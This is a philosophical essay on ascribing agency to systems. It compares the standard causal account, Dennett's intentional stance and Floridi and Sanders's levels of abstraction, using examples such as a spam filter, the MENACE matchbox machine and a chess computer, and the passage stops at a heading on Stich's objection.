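# Levels of Abstraction and the Intentional Stance: Two Ways of Ascribing Agency

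## What it means to call a system an agent

In philosophy, an agent is something with the capacity to act. To ascribe agency to a system, such as a person, a cat, a company or a computer program, is to judge that it is an agent. Two accounts of the grounds for this judgement don't require finding a mind inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Jeff Sanders, a computer scientist, hold that a system is an agent relative to a chosen set of observable features. Both accounts are easier to understand after the older one they depart from, which is probably still the most widely accepted in the philosophy of action.

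### The standard account of action

In a very loose sense, everything acts, even fire on the log it burns. Ants building a nest act in a sense that fire does not, and a person who knits a sweater or protests an injustice acts intentionally, by using her reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, philosophers have distinguished such intentional actions from what animals do since at least Plato and Aristotle.

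Modern work starts from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who took intentional action as the basic notion and explained all other action in terms of it. Suppose you flip a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar you knew nothing about. You did not mean to alert the burglar, but for Anscombe and Davidson it still counts as your action because the same event was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". A sneeze that alerts the burglar is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action.

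Davidson argued in a 1963 paper that the flipping is intentional because of what caused it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one from Gus. This desire and belief make the trip reasonable from his point of view. Suppose Larry also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus stocked it, but this was not why he went. That desire and belief make the trip look just as reasonable. Davidson argued that only causation can separate the two, so Larry's real reason is the belief and desire that caused the trip.

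Later philosophers added intentions to the causes of action. Michael Bratman argued that wanting clean teeth, and knowing that a dentist cleans them, will not make anyone go to the dentist until they intend to go. On the resulting standard account, an agent acts when its intentional states cause what it does. An intentional state, in this technical sense, is a state that is about something, such as a belief about the weather, a desire for a haircut or an intention to see a dentist. Being an agent therefore depends on inner organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a being has the capacity to act if and only if such states would cause the right movements in the right way.

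The phrase "in the right way" has proved hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. A belief and a desire caused the movement, but loosening his grip was not something he did. With machines, the difficulty starts earlier, because we have to find the beliefs and desires before we can ask how they cause anything.

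### A spam filter

A common kind of email spam filter scores each incoming message on features such as its words and the sender's address, and moves any message that scores above a threshold to the junk folder. When the user moves a message into or out of that folder, the program adjusts the weights behind the score and sorts later messages slightly differently. People readily describe such a program in the language of action, saying, for example, that the filter blocked an invoice because it thought the invoice was a scam.

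On the standard account, that sentence is literally true only if a belief and a desire caused the blocking, such as the belief that the message is junk and the desire to keep junk out of the inbox. An engineer who reads the program will find a table of weights, a score of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.9, and she can trace the whole causal path from the arriving message to the junk folder. Nothing on that path is labeled "desire". She might propose that the threshold is the desire and the score is the belief, but then a thermostat's setting would seem to be a desire too. The standard account gives her no way to test her proposal, because it specifies what beliefs and desires must cause but not what they are.

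The problem with Larry's cream soda is worse for the filter. Blocking the invoice fits a desire to protect the user from fraud, but it fits equally well a desire to keep the inbox short or to do whatever the user last approved of. Davidson relied on causation to pick out the real reason from the merely possible ones, but the filter has only one causal path, and all these descriptions fit it. Larry can at least tell us which wish sent him to the barber, whereas the filter's programmers can tell us only what they themselves wanted.

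The engineer already knows far more about the inside of the filter than anyone knows about the inside of Larry's head, and examining it more closely would not help her. Coeckelbergh (2009) argues more generally, in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, that even if artefacts could have mental states, we have no way to find out whether a particular artefact has them, and the standard account requires such proof. Strictly, we lack this proof for other people too, but in daily life we treat one another as agents based on how we appear and behave.

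A defender of the standard account can reply that ascribing mental states does not require inspecting them directly. Some philosophers ascribe them to animals wherever that best explains what the animals do, and one could treat machines the same way. This reply is reasonable, but it does not obviously justify ascribing mental states to the filter. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent any goal, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire would. The filter's weights and threshold seem to be such a mechanism. Davidson was stricter and ascribed beliefs and desires only to creatures with a language.

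A definition of agency that leaves out mental states can still exclude machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "minimal agency", a notion that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. Their agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria meet these conditions. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent maintain itself through its own metabolism, which leads them to exclude artificial systems.

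### Realism and instrumentalism

Some of the difficulty with the filter comes from an unstated assumption about what an ascription is. Realism is the view that an ascription of belief, desire or agency states a fact about the system. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says that for a realist, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether they have caught a virus. An observer may have to guess from the symptoms, but there is a fact about whether the person is infected. Instrumentalism is the view that an ascription is only a useful way of predicting what the system will do. Navigators, for example, can work out a ship's position by calculating as if the sun circled a stationary earth, without believing that it does.

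Most supporters of the standard account are realists of some kind. They hold that it is right to ascribe mental states to a system only if it has the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems do. For an instrumentalist, it is appropriate to say that a spam filter "wants to keep junk out" if doing so yields successful predictions of what the filter will do. Instrumentalism is not always the more permissive view, since a realist might some day find the required states in a machine, and an instrumentalist would reject an ascription that predicts nothing.

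### Two accounts with different purposes

Dennett's account comes from the philosophy of mind, where the question is what we commit ourselves to when we ascribe beliefs and desires to people or machines. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this taking the intentional stance, one of three strategies of prediction he distinguished. His main example was a chess-playing computer. He thought it a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because an opponent will make the same predictions whether they speak of its beliefs or its information store. Ten years later he made the bolder claim that any system the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He gave the full statement of the theory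 in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

Floridi and Sanders came to agency from computer ethics. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first deciding whether software has a mind. They contrast this "mind-less morality" with an approach, common at least since Montaigne and Descartes, that starts by asking whether the agent has mental states, feelings and emotions. They therefore needed a definition of "agent" that mentions none of these. They first fix a level of abstraction, a finite set of observable features through which to describe the system, and only then ask whether the system meets the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), Floridi recalls that he and Sanders "were forced to develop" the method when they met the problem of defining agents, natural,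 human and artificial. He has since used it on problems as different as the definition of knowledge and the nature of telepresence.

Both accounts depart from the standard one. Dennett still describes agents in terms of beliefs and desires but changes the conditions for doing so, while Floridi and Sanders call systems agents without requiring them to have beliefs or desires.

### Moral agents and moral patients

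In ethics, a moral agent is a source of morally assessable action, and a moral patient is a receiver of it. When a woman pulls a child out of a river, she is the moral agent and the child is the moral patient. Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (reprinted 2011) defines both classes by what can in principle qualify, so a woman who is asleep is still a moral agent. The classes need not coincide. Most people would say that a newborn baby or a dog can be wronged but can't wrong anybody. Floridi and Sanders consider the reverse case, a moral agent that could never be a moral patient, hardly realistic. Such an agent would resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is not affected by anything.

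On the usual view, a moral agent needs much more than agency. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, since a tree performs no act in growing its leaves. A moral agent is one that we can properly hold accountable, which also requires the capacities to choose one's acts freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves several abilities, from grasping concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" to seeing which moral rule applies to a case. Himma finds it reasonable to think that all of this presupposes consciousness, because praise and blame make sense only towards a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

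Suppose the spam filter sends a letter from the hospital to the junk folder, and the user misses an operation. On Himma's conditions the filter is no more accountable than a speed bump, which is Coeckelbergh's example of a thing that directs our behaviour without being an agent. Floridi and Sanders separate two questions that Himma joins: whether something is a source of good or evil, and whether it is responsible. They can therefore admit moral agents that have no free will or mental states, and they openly accept that this enlarges the class of moral agents to include artificial ones. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey 2014) described the view that some or all artefacts can be moral agents as popular in the philosophy of technology. Dennett deliberately left moral agency out of his 1971 definition. He wrote that we can treat a chess computer as an intentional system whatever its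 position in the community of moral agents, or lack of one.

### Where the accounts can be compared

The two accounts have different purposes, so they can only be compared on questions that both answer. One such question is what counts as evidence that a system is an agent. Dennett looks at whether predictions succeed, while Floridi and Sanders look for certain kinds of change in the features they have chosen to observe. A system might do well by one standard and badly by the other.

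Another question is whether agency is a fact about the system. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on a level of abstraction, which someone has to choose. Both accounts therefore give the observer a role, and it is not clear how much of agency is a fact about the system itself.

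The remaining question is what more, if anything, a moral agent needs. An engineer could watch the filter learn from its user for a year, and predict every message it will move, and still not know whether the filter, the company that sells it, or the user who trained it is to blame for the missed operation.

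## How agency is ascribed at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders fix a level of abstraction before they ask about agency. The mathematician Alan Turing worked in the same order in 1950. He declined to define thinking, decided that an interrogator would see only typed answers, and then set out what a machine would have to do to pass. Floridi and Sanders (2004) point out in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* that driving tests also work this way. An examiner watches the candidate drive, and no authority defines an acceptable driver by eyesight, reaction time and coordination.

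To decide whether a system is an agent, one first chooses some observables and fixes their possible values, states which combinations of values can occur, and describes the system as passing from one state to another. One then checks whether the system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

### Observables

A typed variable is a name together with its type, the set of all values it may take. It becomes an observable when we state which feature of the system it represents. In Floridi's example, Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome both introduce a variable h, a rational number, for a person's height, but Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, because they assign different numbers to the same person.

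One might describe a traffic light in Rome with a single observable, colour, of type {red, amber, green}. In Oxford the type needs a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle. In both cases the observer has chosen to ignore how bright the light is, how high it hangs and how long each colour lasts. An engineer building the light would want a finer observable, such as wl, whose value is a positive number giving the wavelength.

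An observable need not be something that anyone measures, or even perceives. It can stand for a feature of a purely conceptual model. It must have well-defined values, though, and Floridi excludes variables that cannot have them, such as one for the beauticians who depilate exactly those people who do not depilate themselves. (Does such a beautician depilate herself? Either answer contradicts the description.)

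Any finite, non-empty set of such observables is a level of abstraction, or LoA. A traffic light can be described at one level by colour alone or at another by wavelength alone. Wine has a tasting level, with observables such as acidity and bouquet, and a purchasing level, with observables such as vintage, supplier and price. Neither level is much use for the other's purpose. Floridi and Sanders call a level with less detail "higher" or "more abstract", and one with more detail "lower" or "more concrete".

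### Behaviour, and how levels fit together

The types of the observables usually allow combinations of values that never occur. Four traffic lights at a crossroads, with three colours each, have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, including green in all directions, which working lights never show. The behaviour of a system at a given level is a predicate, a statement about the observables that is true for the combinations the system can show and false for the rest.

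For a single light described by colour, there is nothing to exclude. At the wavelength level there is a great deal, since any positive number belongs to the type. If λ_red and λ′_red are the lower and upper limits of the red band, and similarly for the other colours, the behaviour is:

(λ_red ≤ wl ≤ λ′_red) or (λ_amber ≤ wl ≤ λ′_amber) or (λ_green ≤ wl ≤ λ′_green)

A reading of 650 nanometres, which is red, satisfies this condition. A reading of 470, which is blue, does not.

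The two descriptions are of the same light, so they ought to agree. Floridi links them by the relation that the colour is c exactly when the wavelength lies between λ_c and λ′_c. A gradient of abstraction, or GoA, is a set of levels, each with its behaviour, joined by relations of this kind. To connect the levels, the relations must satisfy a consistency condition. Let p_A be the behaviour at the abstract level, p_C the behaviour at the concrete level, and P(p_A) the abstract behaviour translated into concrete terms through the relation. Then p_C must imply P(p_A), so whatever the detailed description permits must correspond to something the coarse description permits.

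The traffic light's two levels form a nested gradient, in which each permitted wavelength belongs to exactly one colour and each colour has at least one wavelength. In a disjoint gradient the levels share no observables, as when one level describes a house's plumbing and another its telephone lines. Floridi remarks in passing that a reader who knows Dennett's stances may compare them to a gradient.

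Leaving out observables can make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines a spectator who can see which column of a chessboard each piece stands in, but not which row. To this spectator, a rook that moves along its column appears to stay where it is, and whether a move captures a piece seems to be a matter of chance. This apparent randomness comes entirely from the missing observable and disappears when the spectator can also see the rows.

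### States and transitions

The state of a system at a level of abstraction is the set of values its observables have at a given moment. A system that changes can therefore be treated as a transition system, which consists of a non-empty set of states and a family of transitions between them. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and internal otherwise.

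Suppose a traffic light turns red for cars when a pedestrian presses a button. An observer who records only the colour sees a light that changes by itself, and classifies the change as internal. If she adds an observable for the button, the press becomes an input and the same change becomes external. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives a similar example with a car. To someone who observes the speed but not the accelerator, the time or the petrol consumption, acceleration to 60 miles per hour looks like an internal transition. The light and the car stay the same however they are described. Moving to a lower level of abstraction can turn internal transitions into external ones, because the cause becomes observable, and moving to a higher level can do the reverse.

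A transition may also be non-deterministic, meaning that the same state can lead to any of several next states. Floridi and Sanders expect this to be usual, since most levels omit the observables that would determine which state comes next. As with the chess spectator, the indeterminacy may come only from the description, and the system itself may be deterministic.

### The three criteria

Why these criteria and not others? The argument begins from a human being, Jan, whom everyone accepts as an agent. At a very abstract level, all we can say of Jan is that he is a system in an environment who starts a change in it, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. An earthquake does as much. Since hardly anyone would call an earthquake an agent, the level is too abstract, and Floridi and Sanders add observables until the description captures more of what sets Jan apart. They propose that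 the right level is probably one at which we can check three things:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other. The system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus, by an internal transition. It must therefore have at least two states.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

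A hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition, and controls the heater accordingly, is only interactive. If it could also change state by itself and revise its criteria for heating the room, it would be an agent.

Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are all properties of transitions, so they depend on the level of abstraction just as transitions do. A rock erodes over centuries, and it absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night. But at the level of someone watching with the naked eye from ten metres away for ten seconds, it does not interact with anything. Floridi and Sanders say that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive if we leave out gravity and air resistance. They say it becomes adaptive if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also observe the whistling sound it makes.

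A pendulum described in this last way meets all three criteria, so it should count as an agent, though Floridi and Sanders do not draw this conclusion. I think either the criteria are weaker than they look or the example stretches the word "adaptive". Air resistance shortens the swing, but whether it changes the rule of the swing depends on how we stated the rule.

### MENACE, a matchbox machine that learns

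Floridi and Sanders's most fully worked example is the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, which the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing many games. It consists of matchboxes, coloured beads and a person who follows written instructions.

MENACE plays O and moves first. If we treat rotations and reflections of the board as the same position, there are about 300 positions in which O has to move, and MENACE has one matchbox for each. Each colour of bead stands for a square, and a box holds only the colours of squares that are still empty. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the square it stands for. The opponent then plays X, and the operator repeats the process with the box for the new position, for at most five moves by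 O.

After each game, the operator adjusts every box that MENACE used. If MENACE lost, the operator removes the bead picked from each box. After a draw, the operator puts that bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

An empty board allows only three different openings: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. Suppose the first box starts with four beads for each, so MENACE opens in the centre with a probability of 4/12, or one third. If it opens there and wins, the box then holds seven centre beads out of fifteen, and the probability rises to 47%. If it loses, three out of eleven remain, and the probability falls to 27%. Over many games the losing plays become rare and eventually, according to Floridi and Sanders, impossible. MENACE has then learned to play noughts and crosses, in the sense that it never loses.

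At the single-game level, the observables are the board position at each turn and the result, but not the boxes. MENACE is interactive, because X's move is its input and its own move is its output. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous, since nothing visible at this level determines which move it will make. This reading of autonomy is somewhat generous, because apart from the opening, MENACE moves only in response to X, even if we cannot predict the response. MENACE is not adaptive at this level, because we cannot tell from a single game whether its way of choosing moves ever changes, so it is not an agent.

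At the tournament level, the observer watches a whole series of games, still without seeing the boxes. MENACE remains interactive and autonomous, but statistics will show that it chooses differently in later games than in earlier ones. For instance, it may open in the centre more often or stop making a reply that used to lose. Its rule for choosing has evolved through play, so it is also adaptive, and therefore an agent. Repetition plays the same part in another of Floridi and Sanders's examples, in which one toss of a coin can't show whether the coin is fair but a long series can.

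At the system level, the observer also sees the matchboxes, the beads and the manual. MENACE is still interactive and autonomous, but it is not adaptive, because the observer can see that the operator has been following the same instructions all along and that only the contents of the boxes have changed. It is therefore not an agent at this level.

### Why the verdict changes

The tournament and system levels disagree about what counts as the same state. Write n(s, i) for the number of beads in the box for position s that stand for play i. MENACE then chooses play i with the probability

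n(s, i) / (the total number of beads in box s)

At the tournament level, the state includes the position s but not the beads. From the same state, the observer sees MENACE open in the centre a third of the time on Monday and nearly half the time on Friday, so the rule must have changed.

At the system level, the numbers n(s, i) are part of the state. An empty board with four centre beads and an empty board with seven are therefore different states, which lead to different probabilities. The same formula gives the probabilities for both, from the first game to the thousandth. Once we can see that the probabilities follow from the stored numbers, a change in what the system does is a change of state, and the rule stays fixed.

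The same thing happens with SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure under it. An observer who records only these properties sees the paint change by itself, so it appears autonomous but meets no other criterion for agency. If the observer also has data about the structure, Floridi and Sanders classify the paint as an agent. If the observer has a model of how the paint works as well, its changes follow directly from the input, and it no longer counts as an agent. Calling the paint an agent is less convincing than calling MENACE one, since paint that reacts to vibration seems to be interactive without any change in its rules.

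*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* concludes that MENACE does not adapt at the system level, which seems hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of adaptability. The definition adds that where a system stores its transition rules in its internal state and we can see them there, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. This seems to describe MENACE at the system level exactly. The beads are visible, they fix the probability of every play, and playing games changes them.

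One could reconcile the two by treating the manual as a rule and the beads as data that the rule consults. This division is optional, because the beads are also a table of instructions for what to play. The same problem arises with programs, since a program can store part of its own instructions as data and rewrite them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, treats this point more closely, distinguishing artificial agents by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. It also separates the user's view of them from the designer's.

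Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar result from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by pursuing a goal over time. They consider a policy, a mapping from each input to an action. If any change in output counts as adaptation, the policy adapts, because different inputs produce different actions. If adaptation requires responding differently to the same input, the policy does not adapt, because it is a fixed function. They cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to.

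Abel and colleagues extend the argument to the other marks of agency, including where we draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings and whether the system is the source of its own actions. Their case is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. It is still useful support because it starts from a different list of criteria and does not rely on levels of abstraction in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

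The reasoning about MENACE may also apply to people. If a complete description of a person's brain showed that fixed laws determined each change from the previous state and the input, then the person would not be adaptive at that level either. Nobody observes people at such a level, and Floridi and Sanders require only that the level they choose admit human beings as agents. Still, failing to be an agent at some very detailed level does not count against machines in particular.

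### Which level to use for software

If the verdict depends on the level, the choice of level matters, and Floridi and Sanders base it on what the people who deal with a system can see. Users of early software could read the code and inspect the whole state of the program, so the system level suited them. Most users of modern commercial software can do neither, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for them. This corresponds to watching MENACE's tournament without opening the boxes. Floridi and Sanders think that the moral accountability of artificial agents became a pressing issue only when people began running programs they could not look inside.

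They apply this to email filters. A user sees which messages arrive and which the filter removes, and finds that the filter comes to match her preferences, so at her level it is an agent. The engineer from the earlier example, who can read the weights and the instructions for updating them, sees a fixed procedure operating on changing numbers, so at her level it is not. The two women need not disagree, provided each says which level she is using.

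This resolves the dispute neatly, but it oddly implies that a user would lose her grounds for calling the filter an agent if the company published its code and she read it. She would then be at the engineer's level, although the filter would sort her mail exactly as before. Floridi and Sanders accept that the levels are "at variance", but Floridi denies that every verdict is therefore equally good, because we can compare levels by how well they serve their purpose.

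### What the criteria leave out

The procedure does not require an agent to have beliefs, goals or reasons. MENACE counts as an agent at the tournament level whether or not we say it wants to win. If the operator of a second machine mistakenly added beads after a loss and removed them after a win, that machine would get steadily worse at noughts and crosses. It would still respond to its opponent, make moves that its observers could not predict and change its rules for choosing moves through play. It would therefore be just as much an agent as MENACE, because the criteria require a system's rules to change but not to improve.

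Floridi and Sanders give two reasons for leaving goals out. The first is that including them would make no difference to their comparison of human and artificial agents. Adding an observable for goal-directed behaviour is easy, and many engineers do it, but artificial systems can show such behaviour too. A person and a machine treating a patient in a hospital would both show it, so the observable would not help us tell them apart.

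The second reason is that Floridi and Sanders want their account to cover organisations and other cases in which good or harm comes from many interacting parties. A company interacts with its employees and other companies, makes internal changes of its own accord and revises its decision-making strategies, so at a suitable level of abstraction it is an agent. Requiring goals would make some of these cases harder to understand, since the parties may not share a goal.

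They leave out beliefs and intentions because, much as Coeckelbergh argued, we can't count on access to an agent's mind. Stating a level of abstraction limits the analysis to what the observer has declared observable.

These arguments work well for comparing people with machines, but less well for separating agents from everything else. A requirement that agents pursue goals would probably exclude the whistling pendulum, which meets the three criteria. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus also meet the criteria, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to human beings or other organisms. Few people would count each tentacle as an agent in the sense that the octopus is one.

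Adding a goal condition is difficult because, as Abel and colleagues point out, any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to aim at 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to aim at rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from the rest. One common choice, which they trace to Dennett, is to ask how useful it is to explain the system in terms of its goals.

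## How agency is ascribed from the intentional stance

Dennett judges a description that ascribes goals by what it lets us predict. He thinks we turn to the intentional stance when we cannot use either of two other strategies, the physical stance or the design stance. He was still writing about the theory decades after 1971, for example in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*.

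### Three strategies of prediction

From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this strategy always works in principle. For a complicated system, though, it needs more information and calculation than anyone can manage. With computers, we mostly use it when something simple has gone wrong, as when we predict that a machine will not respond because it is unplugged.

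From the design stance, we ignore the physical details, assume that the system has a certain design, and predict that it will behave accordingly. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the time on its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken, and to predict what it will do when full of liquid helium, we would have to go back to physics. The strategy also works for living things, whose parts have functions too. A gardener can predict that heavy pruning will make a shrub grow denser without knowing any plant chemistry.

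Dennett calls function "purpose-relative", which leaves open whose purpose counts. We could go by what a part's maker intended, but then we are already ascribing beliefs and desires to the maker. Or we could look only at what the part contributes to the whole, as we have to with a kidney.

From the intentional stance, we assume that a system works as designed and that the design is good, so we predict that it will do whatever is most rational given its goals and information. We don't need to know how the system works, but we do have to identify its goals and information correctly and work out the rational action ourselves. Our prediction can fail if the system breaks down, or if it works as designed but the design is poor.

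### The strategy step by step

*True Believers* describes the intentional strategy as a procedure. First, we decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Next, we work out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on its left and cheese at another on its right. Since it can see both, it ought to believe that they are there. It also ought to want to eat and to stay away from cats. A rational animal with these beliefs and desires would go right, and we all expect the mouse to do so, even if we know nothing about its brain and have never seen a mouse in a maze.

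Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to the system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. Someone who spends an hour in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but we do not expect him to know it, because it does not interest him. Few people would believe someone who watched another person load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded.

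The rule ascribes somewhat too many beliefs, since people forget things, and it ascribes no false ones. Dennett allows a false belief only if it has a history made up mostly of true ones. A man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. It follows that believers mostly believe truths. Dennett doubts that we could count a person's beliefs, but if we could, he expects the rule would cover all but perhaps a tenth of them.

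To ascribe desires, we start from a short list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the person believes to be a good means to these. Language makes much more specific desires possible. Without it, we would hardly have grounds to say that someone wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett thinks that language also makes desires look more precise than they are. A customer who orders baked beans has no number in mind, but would have to think of one if the waiter asked how many.

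Ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. According to Dennett, this circularity turned the philosopher W. V. Quine against talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett avoids it by assuming rationality, meaning that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

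### The chess computer in three stances

Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer is easier to follow with a simple position on the board, though he does not describe one. Chess players name each square by a letter for its column, from a to h starting at White's left, and a number for its row, counting from White's side.

You play White. The computer has its king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. You have your king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on e1 and a knight, which you have just moved to d5. It is the computer's turn, and its rook can take your knight, leaving the two sides with equal pieces. But the rook would then no longer guard the back row, and your rook could move to e8 and give checkmate, because the computer's pawns block its king's escape.

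From the physical stance, we would trace the electrical signals through the machine from the moment we enter a move until it prints a reply. This would give the right answer, but Dennett calls it "a pointless and herculean labor".

From the design stance, the prediction depends on the program. A program that tries each of its legal moves, counts the pieces left and plays the move with the best count will take the knight and lose. If it also tries each of your replies, it will find the checkmate and reject the capture. Eleven of its sixteen legal moves leave you with neither a capture nor a checkmate on your next turn, so they tie, and its tie-breaking rule determines which one it plays. Someone who has read the program can therefore predict the exact move, even if it is a pointless one such as moving the rook to a8.

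From the intentional stance, we ask what a good player would do. Such a player sees the whole board and wants to avoid checkmate and win back the missing piece. Without knowing anything about the program, we can predict that the computer will not take the knight yet, because that would allow checkmate on e8. We can rule out three other moves for the same reason, and a fourth because it lets your knight attack the king and rook together. Seven moves are useful because they remove the danger on the back row, which makes capturing the knight a real threat. Six are pawn moves that open an escape square for the king, and the seventh moves the king to f8, where it guards e8.

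We cannot say which of the seven moves the computer will play. Dennett expects this, because in a typical position only perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit. The strategy is useful because it rules out the rest, and sometimes it leaves only one. If the computer were playing White and you had just taken its knight, anyone who knows chess would confidently predict that it would move its rook to e8.

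For the program that looks only at its own move, the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction and the design stance gives the right one. In general, it is better to rely on the design if we know it and the machine is working, but we often don't know it. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player. He saw no inconsistency in switching between stances. The same person may take the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

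The prediction also depends on what information we think the computer has. If it had a record of earlier games in which you often overlooked back-row checkmates, it might reasonably take the knight.

### Why a lectern is not an intentional system

Dennett imagines someone applying the same strategy to the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If a correct prediction were enough to make something an intentional system, the lectern would be one, and so would everything else.

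Dennett answers that the description gives us no predictive power we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. We could just as well have said that it hates the room but is afraid of falling over. With the chess computer, by contrast, we started from the rules and aims of chess and predicted, before seeing its move, that it would not take the knight.

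*True Believers* requires that the intentional strategy predict a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, but we can predict much of what would follow. The President would consult the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties, reporters would write about it, and readers of the editorials would write letters to the editors. No practical extension of physics or biology could predict these events.

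*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* interprets Dennett's answer about the lectern as a condition that we must need the intentional stance to predict the system. The lectern fails this condition because the physical stance predicts it just as well. This interpretation raises the worry that someone clever enough to predict people by physics alone could deny that people have beliefs. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

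In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes the stricter condition that we may use the concepts of belief and desire only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. In the chess position, advancing a pawn to h6 and moving the king to f8 are different movements, but both make sense as ways to stop the checkmate. The lectern does only one thing, so there is nothing to unify. Bennett's condition is also meant to exclude the thermostat, which Dennett admits as a very simple intentional system. It improves on the condition that we must need the stance, because it does not depend on how clever the observer is.

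### Rationality, error and breakdown

Dennett begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this assumption downward when its behaviour contradicts it. A perfectly rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and never believe a contradiction. In practice, we need only assume that the system reaches the conclusions that matter to its present situation. If the mouse believed that there was a cat on the left, and that it should not go left if there was a cat there, but could fail to put the two together, we could not use those beliefs to predict which way it would go.

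The assumption is often good because natural selection has made animals that mostly respond to their surroundings in ways that suit their needs. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. A law relating the stimulus to bodily movements would imply that the mouse takes four steps and jabs at the air. We expect it to take a fifth step because we assume it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it.

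When a prediction fails, Dennett says, we normally look for something the system did not know or a goal we misjudged before we give up the assumption of rationality. If the computer takes the knight and allows checkmate, you may at first suspect a trap. After several such games, you may decide that it never looks at its opponent's replies. You would then be predicting its moves from the design stance, using an idea of how the program works. If instead the screen went dark, you would look for a physical cause.

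The method also doesn't give a clear answer in some cases, such as when people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett holds that there may then be no fact about exactly what the person believes. He compares the problem to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted.

Successful predictions from the intentional stance also leave rationality unexplained. Dennett confidently predicts that more than nine hundred out of a thousand mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five, but if they did, we would learn nothing about how they worked it out. He says that a theorist who explains behaviour by signals and messages in the brain takes out a "loan of intelligence", since something must understand the messages. The theorist repays the loan by finding mechanisms that do the same job without understanding anything. Dennett therefore thinks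 that theorists should move from the intentional stance to the design stance whenever they can.

### Stich's objection

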